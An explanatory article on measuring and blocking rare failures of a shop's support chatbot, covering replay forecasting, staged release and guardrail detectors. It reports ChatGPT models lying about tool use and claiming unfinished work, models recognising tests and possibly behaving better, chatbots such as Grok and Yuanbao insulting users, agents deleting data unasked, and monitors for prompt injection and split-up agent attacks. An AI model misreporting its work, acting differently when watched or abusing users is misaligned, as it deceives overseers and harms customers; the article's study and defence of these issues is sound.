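Subset simulation can start without a single failure if testers can score how close each reply comes to one. Suppose the shop's staff score rudeness from 0 to 100. They generate replies to 100 random conversations and keep the 10 conversations with the rudest replies. The lowest of those 10 scores becomes the cut-off. They then make small changes to these conversations to build the set back up to 100, accepting a change only if the new reply scores at least as high as the cut-off. Then they repeat the process with a higher cut-off.

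After the staff have kept 10% at each of three levels, suppose that 20 of the 100 replies in the last set are insults. The estimated probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002

The staff have measured the rate of a 1 in 5,000 event with 370 replies, 100 at the start and 90 more for each new set. A random sample of 370 would have had a 7% chance of containing an insult.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models in a system called RARETRAP. The researchers looked for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and for answers that were almost entirely repetition. Both kinds waste computing resources and are easy to score. The method needs only the model's replies, so the researchers could use it on commercial models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the cut-offs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719,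 then 8,118, then 20,000. After 3,700 replies, the estimated probability of an answer reaching 20,000 tokens was 0.000335. A random sample of that size would contain about one such answer. For GPT-5.4 the estimate was 0.013.

Eshra and colleagues stress that their estimates are "controlled reference measures" and do not show how often users would get overlong answers. Their system uses a small model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into 40-token prompts, which need not resemble anything a person would write. When the researchers sent these prompts to Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them. Changing the small model also changed the results. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimated chance of an overlong answer was 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.9% with another. Developers can still use these figures to compare models on the same prompts, but multiplying either one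 by a month's traffic would not give a meaningful count of failures.

The researchers did a limited check of the arithmetic. In four settings, they ran the method five times and compared it with direct sampling, and the average estimates fell within the 95% intervals. The researchers make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events, and they warn that many replies with the same score can bias the result.

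For the shop, the main obstacle is scoring how close each reply is to a failure. Rudeness can be scored because it has degrees, and an assistant may become curt before it becomes insulting. A leak usually has no such warning signs. A reply with the right customer's address is no closer to a leak than a reply with no address, so the staff could not choose the best 10%.

### When the judge makes mistakes

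All these methods focus on extreme cases, and some may appear extreme only because the judge misclassified replies. Suppose the staff generate 100 replies to each of 1,000 harmless conversations, and their judge wrongly flags 1 reply in 1,000. About 90 conversations will get one false flag and about 5 will get two or more. The ten highest elicitation probabilities will appear to be 0.01 or 0.02, and the staff will fit their line entirely to the judge's mistakes.

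A single false flag can greatly inflate an importance sampling estimate. In the rival's example, a harmless reply has a weight of 0.9999/0.79, or about 1.27, because both models often write such replies. One false flag in 500 replies would add 0.0025 to the estimate, 25 times the true insult rate. As in the earlier tests, the staff should read the flagged replies, starting with those that have the largest weights.

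### Which error is worse?

When researchers compare methods, they need a rule for scoring wrong estimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show that the choice of rule can change which method looks best. One common rule, the Itakura–Saito loss, gives a penalty of

t/e − log(t/e) − 1

where t is the true rate and e the estimate. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, which is awkward because some methods often return zero when their search finds nothing. The average error in powers of ten, which Jones and colleagues report, treats both directions alike but also breaks down at zero.

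Parulekar and Liu propose a rule for scoring estimates that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much more to penalize guessing too low. They used it to compare methods on models with one to four layers, far smaller than any commercial model. A failure meant that the model chose one particular next token, with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their own method, which multiplies conditional probabilities inside the model, often did best when errors in both directions were penalized about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate could do best when underestimates were penalized much more.

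The shop could reasonably use different rules for its two failures. If it underestimates leaks, it may release an assistant that exposes customers' data. If it overestimates insults, it may delay a good update or pay people to look for a problem that hardly exists. It should choose both rules before seeing the estimates.

### Access to the model and changes in traffic

The shop uses an outside supplier's model, so its staff can't change the model's internal activations and may not see the token probabilities. They can still forecast from repeated replies, reweight their targeted tests, or try subset simulation. The supplier can also use the methods that need this access, but it would need the shop's standing instructions, help pages and tools to reproduce what customers see. No method that studies only the model can estimate the rate of leaks caused by a faulty order lookup or cache.

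Even a good estimate becomes outdated when the mix of queries changes. Suppose a courier strike makes legal threats from customers five times as common, so that 1 reply in 1,000 responds to one. The insult rate rises from 20 to 100 per million replies, although the assistant is no more likely than before to insult a customer who makes such a threat. Jones and colleagues tested what happens when the number of queries grows, but not when the kind of query changes. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that users may find new uses and attackers may adapt.

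The staff can prepare for such changes by keeping a separate failure rate for each kind of conversation. During the strike, they would only have to replace the old share of legal threats with the new one and recalculate. They have to get that share by counting legal threats in recent conversations with real customers, because invented scenarios and random prompts can't provide it.

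## What does replaying real conversations show before a release?

The shop's logs already contain messages from calm customers, angry customers and customers threatening legal action, in the proportions the shop actually receives them. Before releasing a new version of the assistant, the staff can take past conversations, remove the old version's last reply and have the new version write another. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. It shows how the new version would have answered real customers, without any customer seeing the answers.

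### The five steps

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the method as follows:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has defined yet.
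4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the judge's instructions for each kind, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same judge on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The judge has to stay the same between the last two steps, because a small change in its false positive rate can look like a large change in how often a rare failure occurs. Even then, a forecast that matches the measured rate shows only that the judge flagged the same share of replies both times. If the judge makes the same mistakes both times, the forecast and the check will both be wrong.

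Each replay produces one reply, and the conversation before it was with the old version. That could mislead the shop, where the assistant's insults follow an earlier curt reply of its own. Because the earlier replies are only as curt as the old version was, the replay would overestimate insults from a new version that is never curt and underestimate them from one that turns curt more easily than the old version. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues got no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but a failure that builds up over a conversation may be an exception.

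### Forecasts for ChatGPT

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive models: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A judge graded replies for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done.

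The researchers compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that each failure will stay as common as it was under the previous model. The other uses "challenging prompts", a test set that OpenAI built from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved.

Replay was better than challenging prompts at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right 12 times (92%) and challenging prompts 7 times (54%). Replay was right in all five cases where the two methods disagreed, but three of those concerned extremism, where the challenging prompts had drawn no unsafe answers from any of the models and so predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and challenging prompts in 16.

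The forecasts of actual rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show the range, in failures per 100,000 replies:

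| Failure | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lies about tools more than tripled, and replay predicted the new rate almost exactly. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common as before and 21 times as common as forecast. Harassment, the category closest to the shop's insults, rose slightly, although replay had predicted a fall of about a third.

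Overall, replay's forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change. The main scoring rule measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were correct. By this rule, replay did better for 11 of the 20 failures but no better on average (p = 0.66, so chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to replay about two times in three). The average depends heavily on a few common failures. Leaving out fabricated facts alone would turn it in replay's favour, and leaving out lies about tools would make it much worse for replay.

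Replay did better when failure rates changed more between versions. For 8 of the 11 failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, replay had a smaller error than a forecast that reused the previous version's rate. The other 9 changed less, so the previous version's rate was already close, and replay had the smaller error for only 3 of them. The shop could therefore keep last month's insult rate as its default forecast and use replay mainly as a warning that something has changed.

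The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but not strictly before the release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved their replay software after the model came out, and registered a second set on 20 April. They later found errors in the figures for both simpler forecasts. With those corrected, replay still estimated rates better than challenging prompts did (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not count this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

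### Unfaithful replays and changed conversations

A replay can give inaccurate rates because the test environment differs from the live product, or because users' conversations change after the release. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues first had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period of use. This ruled out a change in conversations, so any gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the environment. To isolate the effect of the conversations, they then compared this replay with one in which GPT-5.4 answered GPT-5.2's conversations.

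Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's. They have since fixed this.

Changes in what people ask are harder to correct for, because next month's conversations aren't available to replay. A new feature, a news event or the Christmas season can cause such a change. In the ChatGPT data, the typical failure rate varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the standing instructions may explain part of this. The researchers now suspect they should have used only the most recent conversations. If the shop replayed conversations from before the courier strike, it would miss most of the rise in insults.

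OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a later release, reduces the first problem by comparing replays of the same kind of past conversations with GPT-5.5 and the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Errors that affect both replays should largely cancel. For GPT-5.5, replayed and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI had changed its replay software so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. A company that keeps improving its method can therefore miss the fifth step, the only one that shows whether the forecasts were accurate.

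### Simulated tools

Tools make replay harder because their results depend on things outside the conversation. If the shop's new assistant replayed a March conversation about a late parcel and looked up the order today, it would find that the parcel had arrived in April. If the assistant could issue refunds, any it issued during the test would pay out real money.

Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' replies. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, where a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. The simulator had the original conversation, the program code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

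A judge model then saw a real and a replayed continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. The replay fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the two later releases, replays fooled the judge less often, 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

As with Bloom, tests with simulated tools can't show whether the shop's real tools work. A simulator that had learned from normal order lookups would return the right customer's record even if the real lookup sometimes returned the wrong one, so the shop has to test the lookup separately.

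### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would with real users. Replay should reduce this awareness, since nearly all of the text comes from people who were really using the product.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they had separate copies of the model classify conversations as real use or tests. The copies labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations such as coding benchmarks. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py made the traditional tests recognisable. Many of the real conversations labelled as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

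The other two measures were based on the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before it answered. In real use, the model wrote that someone was evaluating its alignment in 0.018% of this reasoning, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in tests designed to measure alignment. Reasoning about graders or oversight in general appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of traditional tests. On all three measures, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

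Newer results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. These figures are not directly comparable with those for GPT-5.2, because the tasks involved simulated tools and the original traffic came from several models. Still, they suggest that a newer model may more often notice a replay, or at least mention it.

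OpenAI used that replay mainly to compare how often the two models did things that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra was flagged 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times, so Astra had 53% fewer flags. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer, so stated awareness of being tested does not explain its better result. Awareness that a model didn't state could still explain part of it.

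### Public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for letting their chats be collected and released. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The estimated failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. When two models were compared using WildChat, the one with the lower estimated failure rate also had the lower real rate 63.9% of the time, somewhat better than the 50% expected by chance.

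Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed WildChat with five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Individual forecasts varied widely in accuracy, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for six failures connected with tools and longer tasks than for the other failures. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

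WildChat is a poor substitute for the shop's own logs because its users were not waiting for parcels, and few of their conversations lasted long enough for an assistant to become curt. A business with no customers yet could still use it for a rough comparison between two suppliers' models.

### Insults, leaks and the 1 in 200,000 floor

OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, or 5 per million. The shop's insults, at 20 per million, are more common than this limit, but its leaks, at 2 per million, are rarer.

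If the staff replay 200,000 conversations, they can expect four insults and have a 98% chance of seeing at least one. The judge will also flag about 200 harmless replies, which one person can read in three and a half hours. Four insults would give only a rough estimate of the rate, with an exact interval of 5 to 51 per million. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version had doubled the insult rate, the staff would need about 930,000 replies from each version, which means replaying nearly a month's traffic twice. The 200,000 replays would have only a 33% chance of containing a leak, even if they reproduced whatever causes leaks. Failures below the floor require the methods for estimating failures before anyone has seen them.

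If the staff know what triggers the insults, they can compare the two versions with far fewer replays. In a month, about 200 of the assistant's replies go to angry customers who mention a lawyer late in a long conversation. If the staff replay each of these conversations ten times, the current version should produce about 200 insults in 2,000 replies, and it would be obvious if the new version produced twice as many. They still need a random sample in case the new version insults some other kind of customer.

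New kinds of failure have to be more common before an audit can reliably find them. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Under that assumption, they could be fairly confident of catching anything that occurred at a rate of 29 per million or more. A failure as rare as the shop's insults would fall below this threshold if nobody had defined it in advance. There is also little evidence that the audit works. Its one success came with hindsight, on calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

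### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives the new version to a small share of customers before everyone gets it. This avoids both sources of replay error, because the tools are real and customers respond to what the new version wrote. The drawback is that the new version writes few replies at first, and customers see all of them.

One per cent of the shop's traffic for a week is about 2,300 replies. There is about a 5% chance that at least one of them contains an insult, a 0.5% chance that at least one contains a leak, and a 63% chance that none goes to an angry customer who mentions a lawyer. After a week with no insults, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the insult rate of about 1,300 per million, which is 65 times the current rate. At 1% of traffic, it would take 65 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing an insult. At half the traffic, it would take nine days,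 and about three insults to real customers would be expected in that time.

The first stage is good at limiting damage. Suppose the new version insults customers ten times as often as the old one. A full release would produce about 46 insults in the first week, while a 1% release would produce about one every two weeks. A small stage can also find more frequent faults quickly. If the new version insulted a customer in 1 of every 500 replies, a 1% release would have a 99% chance of producing at least one insult in its first week.

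The staff should assign the new version by customer so that nobody switches versions mid-conversation. They should also decide in advance what to look for and who can stop the release, because ratings from a small group can be misleading, as they were for GPT-4o. OpenAI now restricts its own employees' use of Astra-class coding agents at first, and its monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work.

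### What a small team can copy

The shop doesn't need access to a model's internals for any of this. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat conversations to 15 models from four companies through the APIs that paying developers use. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which makes some kinds of dishonesty harder to judge, but they can see an insult in the reply.

To replay a conversation properly, the shop must have saved the messages, the retrieved help pages and the result of every tool call. If the new version makes the same order lookup as the old one, the software can return the saved result. If it makes a different lookup, another model can invent a plausible result. The test should never be able to change a real order.

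A team without enough saved conversations can start with simulated customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank does this for an assistant that handles bank cards. One model plays the customer, and simulated tools answer the assistant's requests. The team compares each proposed change with the current version, and only changes that pass go on to a test with real customers.

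Nubank compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of an earlier assistant. The versions' average scores in simulation correlated closely with their scores in real conversations, though four versions is a small sample. In a later live test, an assistant developed with simulation scored 36.69 points higher on a customer satisfaction measure than its predecessor, but the test did not measure how much of that gain came from simulation. The method also would not find the shop's insults. Even if none of the 250 conversations failed, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and simulated customers may not lose their tempers as real ones do.

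Replaying real conversations requires permission from the people in them. OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats and business accounts, removed identifying details automatically, and published only totals. The shop could follow the same rules, and when it asks for consent, it should mention that other companies supply the model and the judge. Local law may require more. Publishing the conversations would need a further, explicit agreement, like the one WildChat's users gave.

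Removing personal details can break a replay, since an order lookup needs an order number. Staff can instead replace names, addresses and numbers with invented ones, using the same replacement for each throughout a conversation and in the saved tool results.

Consent can also bias the result. Customers who are about to call a lawyer may be less willing than others to let the shop use their conversations. If they agree half as often, the replay will show about 10 insults per million replies when the true rate is 20.

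## What stops an offensive reply before the user sees it?

Tests such as replays won't find every way a new version can insult someone, so the shop also needs to check each reply before the customer sees it. How much this check helps depends on what makes an application offensive. In the documented cases, the developer had changed the application, the user had provoked it, or nobody could identify a trigger. Sometimes more than one of these was true.

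### Grok, DPD and Yuanbao

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, in some cases without any prompting. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update late on 7 July had brought back old instructions. xAI experimented with the instructions and narrowed the cause to three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. They were in force for 16 hours.

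That may not be the whole explanation, because xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). In its *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), the Office of Senator Hickenlooper mentions another antisemitic comment from May and claims that Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope over 100 times in an hour. That is five times the number of insults the shop's assistant produces in a month.

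In January 2024 the support chatbot of DPD, a parcel company, swore at a customer, Ashley Beauchamp. According to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, DPD blamed a system update from the day before and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. But Beauchamp had also encouraged the chatbot by asking it to exaggerate its hatred of DPD, and it called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. Fortune (2024) quotes a reply in which the chatbot said it would be helpful "even if it means swearing". The shop's definition of an insult excludes abuse that the customer requested, so none of these replies would count. They still embarrassed DPD, since one of Beauchamp's posts got 800,000 views in a day. If the shop wants to prevent such replies too, it needs a separate definition.

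Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, insulted a user who had only asked it to change some code. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reports that it told the user to get lost and called one request dumb. Tencent blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output", and TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) adds that the company ruled out any influence from the user's actions. But Yuanbao insulted this user twice within two hours, and no insults had been reported before, though tens of millions of people used it every day. Something in that conversation probably made an insult likely, even if insults were very rare on average.

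Tencent promised to prevent similar incidents. The next month, a man repeatedly asked Yuanbao to revise a New Year's greeting and got an obscene remark about his mother instead, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026). This time Tencent blamed abnormal outputs in conversations with several turns.

The case closest to the shop's happened at Libra Internet Bank in Romania. *Chatbot-ul unei bănci din România i-a spus unui client „idiotule”*, a news report, describes a customer who told the bank's assistant that he was wasting his time. The assistant told him to talk to a human, called him an idiot, and said it was transferring him to a colleague. The bank explained that AI systems can, in rare cases, reproduce language patterns from their exchanges with users.

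| Cause | Example | Usual pattern | Best early remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Grok | Many failures soon after the change | Test every change and reverse it quickly |
| Provocation | DPD | Anyone who asks in the right way can repeat it | Test with provocative users |
| No known trigger | Yuanbao | Scattered, with no warning | None until testers find the trigger |

A check on the finished reply can help in all three situations because it doesn't depend on knowing the cause, but it may fail. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* describes a student who asked Google's Gemini for help with homework about ageing and got a message telling him to die. Google said at the time that Gemini had safety filters.

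### Guardrails and evaluators

The shop already has a judge that flags insults, so the simplest plan would be to run it on every reply before the shop sends that reply. This would turn the judge from an evaluator into a guardrail, which has to meet stricter requirements.

| | Guardrail | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the customer sees the reply | Usually afterwards, often in batches |
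| Speed | Typically a few milliseconds | Can take seconds or longer |
| A false positive | Withholds a good reply | Wastes a reader's time |
| Power | Can remove text, refuse or request a new reply | Informs tests and repairs |

These distinctions follow hamel.dev, which recommends treating a guardrail's false positives as product bugs because customers notice them. The shop's judge wrongly flags about 1,000 good replies a month. An employee spends 17 hours reading them when the judge is used as an evaluator, but using it as a guardrail would withhold them from customers.

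hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs* suggests deciding by two criteria: whether the evaluator is fast and cheap enough, and how the cost of blocking good replies compares with the cost of sending bad ones. Its advice is almost never to use a slow judge model as a guardrail. The exception is a system in which a faster check handles most replies and the judge sees only the borderline ones.

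### One reply from start to finish

Suppose a customer has been asking about a late parcel for ten messages and now writes that he is going to call a lawyer. An input check runs on this message before the model receives it. The check can recognise the escalating complaint, but it can't detect an insult that the model hasn't written yet.

The staff already know that all the insults go to customers like this one, who receive about 200 replies a month. If the input check passed all 200 of their messages to an employee, it would prevent every insult without any need to check the replies. This works only for known triggers, and a new version of the assistant might insult someone else.

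If the conversation stays with the assistant, the model writes a reply and an output check screens it. The check also needs some of the conversation as input, because the reply alone doesn't show whether the customer asked for a comic roast.

When the output check flags a reply, the software can remove the offensive part. This would have worked at the Romanian bank, where deleting one word would have left a useful answer. It would not work for a reply that suggests asking an adult to read out the instructions, because no single word in it is rude.

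The software can also have the model generate another reply. The assistant insults this kind of customer 1 time in 10, so the software should check the second reply too. It should delete the first reply from the conversation before trying again, because an insult left there may make another more likely. Perez and colleagues found this pattern in the chatbot they tested.

After one or two failed attempts, the software should send a fallback message prewritten by staff, such as "I'm sorry, I can't answer this properly. I'm passing you to a colleague." It then has to make the transfer. If the Romanian bank had only blocked the whole reply, the customer would have avoided the insult but lost the human help that came with it.

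### Text that the customer has already read

Most chatbots show a reply as the model writes it, which is called streaming. If an output check needs the whole reply, the user will have seen the reply before the check finishes. The shop can instead hold the reply back and show it all at once. But if the reply takes four seconds to write, customers will look at an empty box for those four seconds, and some may think the assistant has stopped working.

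As a compromise, the software can hold back one sentence at a time. This shortens the delay, but it has to check each sentence without the rest of the reply. For example, the customer will have read the harmless sentence "Let me put this more simply" by the time the check flags the next one, "Perhaps an adult could read it to you." The software then has to cut the reply short and add the fallback message.

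The shop could also show each reply immediately and delete it if the check flags it. The customer would have time to read the insult and perhaps take a screenshot, so deletion is reasonable only as a backup.

An application that publishes complete posts doesn't have this difficulty. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that it took action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" after it learned of Grok's offensive posts.

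Tests of a check should therefore measure when it raises a flag as well as whether it does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) does this for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. It counts a flag as timely only if it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. The monitors designed to judge the agent's actions scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, at distinguishing harmless conversations from those that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. But all the monitors were poor at raising the flag at the right time. The study tested attacks on agents, not rude replies, but the shop could likewise count only the flags that come before the insult appears on the screen.

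### Word lists, classifiers, probes and judges

The detector that needs the least computation is a list of forbidden words or patterns. It takes almost no time to run, and staff can see exactly why it flagged something. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) reports results for a rule engine with 93 patterns for detecting prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a developer's instructions. The engine took a median of 0.63 milliseconds per text, caught 61% of the malicious texts and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. Another set of rules in the same project caught 84% but wrongly flagged 53%. Similarly, a short list of insults will miss many of them, but adding enough words to catch more will also flag ordinary conversation.

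A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from labelled examples. It gives each text a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the text counts as harmful. It can recognise an insult that contains no rude words if its training examples included similar insults. Some systems instead compare the meaning of a text with that of stored examples. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş combined this method with rules, the check took a median of about 12 milliseconds.

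Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş mention one detector that was 96% accurate on a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless texts. But if it wrongly flagged 4% of the shop's harmless replies, it would withhold 40,000 of them a month.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of the application's model instead of the text. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They estimate that their selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a judge model. Google has used the results in its own products. Customers of a commercial model usually can't see its activations, so the shop would have to ask its supplier to run a probe.

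The most expensive detector to run is a judge model that reads the text along with written instructions. It can consider context, and staff can change its instructions without retraining it. It is also slow. In tests by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, a small judge on a laptop averaged 2.5 seconds per text, about 4,000 times the rule engine's median.

Kramár and colleagues compared probes and judges on the same requests. The look-alikes in the table, which they call "hard negatives", are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened.

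| Detector | Ordinary requests wrongly flagged | Look-alikes wrongly flagged | Single-message attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 63.3% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.9% |

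Newer judge models may do better than these 2025 versions. The larger judge, Pro, wrongly flagged fewer harmless requests than Flash but missed more attacks. Eight other sets of instructions for the judge produced no significant improvement.

The simple probe has the same weakness as an average quality score. It averages over every token, so a short attack inside a very long request hardly changes the result. It missed 99% of attacks hidden in requests of up to about a million tokens. The selected probe calculates a weighted average for each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one, and it missed only 3%. Another probe, which relied on the highest-scoring single tokens, missed none of the hidden attacks but wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long requests. Detecting an insult in one sentence of a long, polite reply is a smaller version of the same problem.

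### Replies that only look offensive

Across all the detectors in the study, false positive rates were 0.1% to 1.9% for ordinary requests and roughly 5% to 25% for single-message look-alikes. This gap matters for insults too, because a support assistant has its own look-alikes.

Quotation is probably the most common cause of false positives. "I'm sorry that the courier called you an idiot" is a kind reply, but a word list will flag it every time because it contains a rude word. A customer who complains about an abusive courier may have every useful answer blocked, because each one mentions what the courier said. The 1,000 false positives a month would therefore be spread unevenly across customers.

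Irony can make a detector miss an offensive reply. "What a brilliant question" may be friendly or contemptuous depending on what came before it, so a detector that reads one sentence at a time cannot tell which it is. A judge that reads the conversation is more likely to get it right.

Dialect is mainly a problem for the input check. Words that sound hostile to an outsider can be affectionate in some regions, and a classifier trained on few examples from those regions may label friendly customers as angry. The assistant usually writes standard English, so its replies are less likely to be mislabeled unless it imitates the customer's dialect.

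Languages other than English need their own tests. The Romanian assistant used "idiotule", the form of "idiot" for addressing a man. A list that contained only "idiot" and matched only whole words would have missed it. The same list could work fairly well in English, where the word has fewer forms.

The shop's staff should therefore build a test set of these difficult replies in every language they support, and report the detector's error rates on it separately from those on ordinary traffic. They can't use cyberattack figures to estimate how often a detector will mistake a quotation for an insult.

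### Two checks in a row

A cascade combines a cheap detector with an expensive one. Kramár and colleagues give it two thresholds. If s is the probe's score and the thresholds are t₁ and t₂, with t₁ lower than t₂, the rule is

s ≤ t₁: allow

t₁ < s < t₂: ask the judge

s ≥ t₂: flag

The judge reviews only cases the probe is uncertain about, which are those that score between the two thresholds. Moving the thresholds closer together sends the judge fewer cases, which saves time and money.

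The researchers chose both thresholds on one set of requests and measured the errors on another. When they sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, but the margins of error were wide, so the ranking is uncertain. Sending more cases to Flash made the results worse, which suggests that the probe was right about some cases that Flash got wrong.

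The shop could use a simpler cascade in which a second check reads only the replies that the first one flags. If the first check is as accurate as the shop's judge, it flags 19 insults and about 1,000 harmless replies a month. Suppose the second check has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. If the two make independent errors, the replies that both flag will include

19 × 0.95 ≈ 18 insults

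1,000 × 0.01 = 10 harmless replies

Precision rises from 1.9% to about 64%, and only about 1 customer message in 1,000 has to wait for the second check.

The assumption of independence is usually too optimistic. The chance that both checks flag a harmless reply is

f₁ × P(second flags | first flagged)

where f₁ is the first check's false positive rate. The second factor equals the second check's ordinary false positive rate only if the first check's mistakes tell us nothing about the second's. In practice, the harmless replies that the first check flags are mostly look-alikes, such as quotations of abuse, and these are difficult for the second check too.

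In the Gemini study, Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary requests but 14% of look-alikes when used as a judge. If the shop's second check wrongly confirmed 14% of the first check's mistakes, about 140 harmless replies would remain flagged instead of 10, and precision would fall to 11%.

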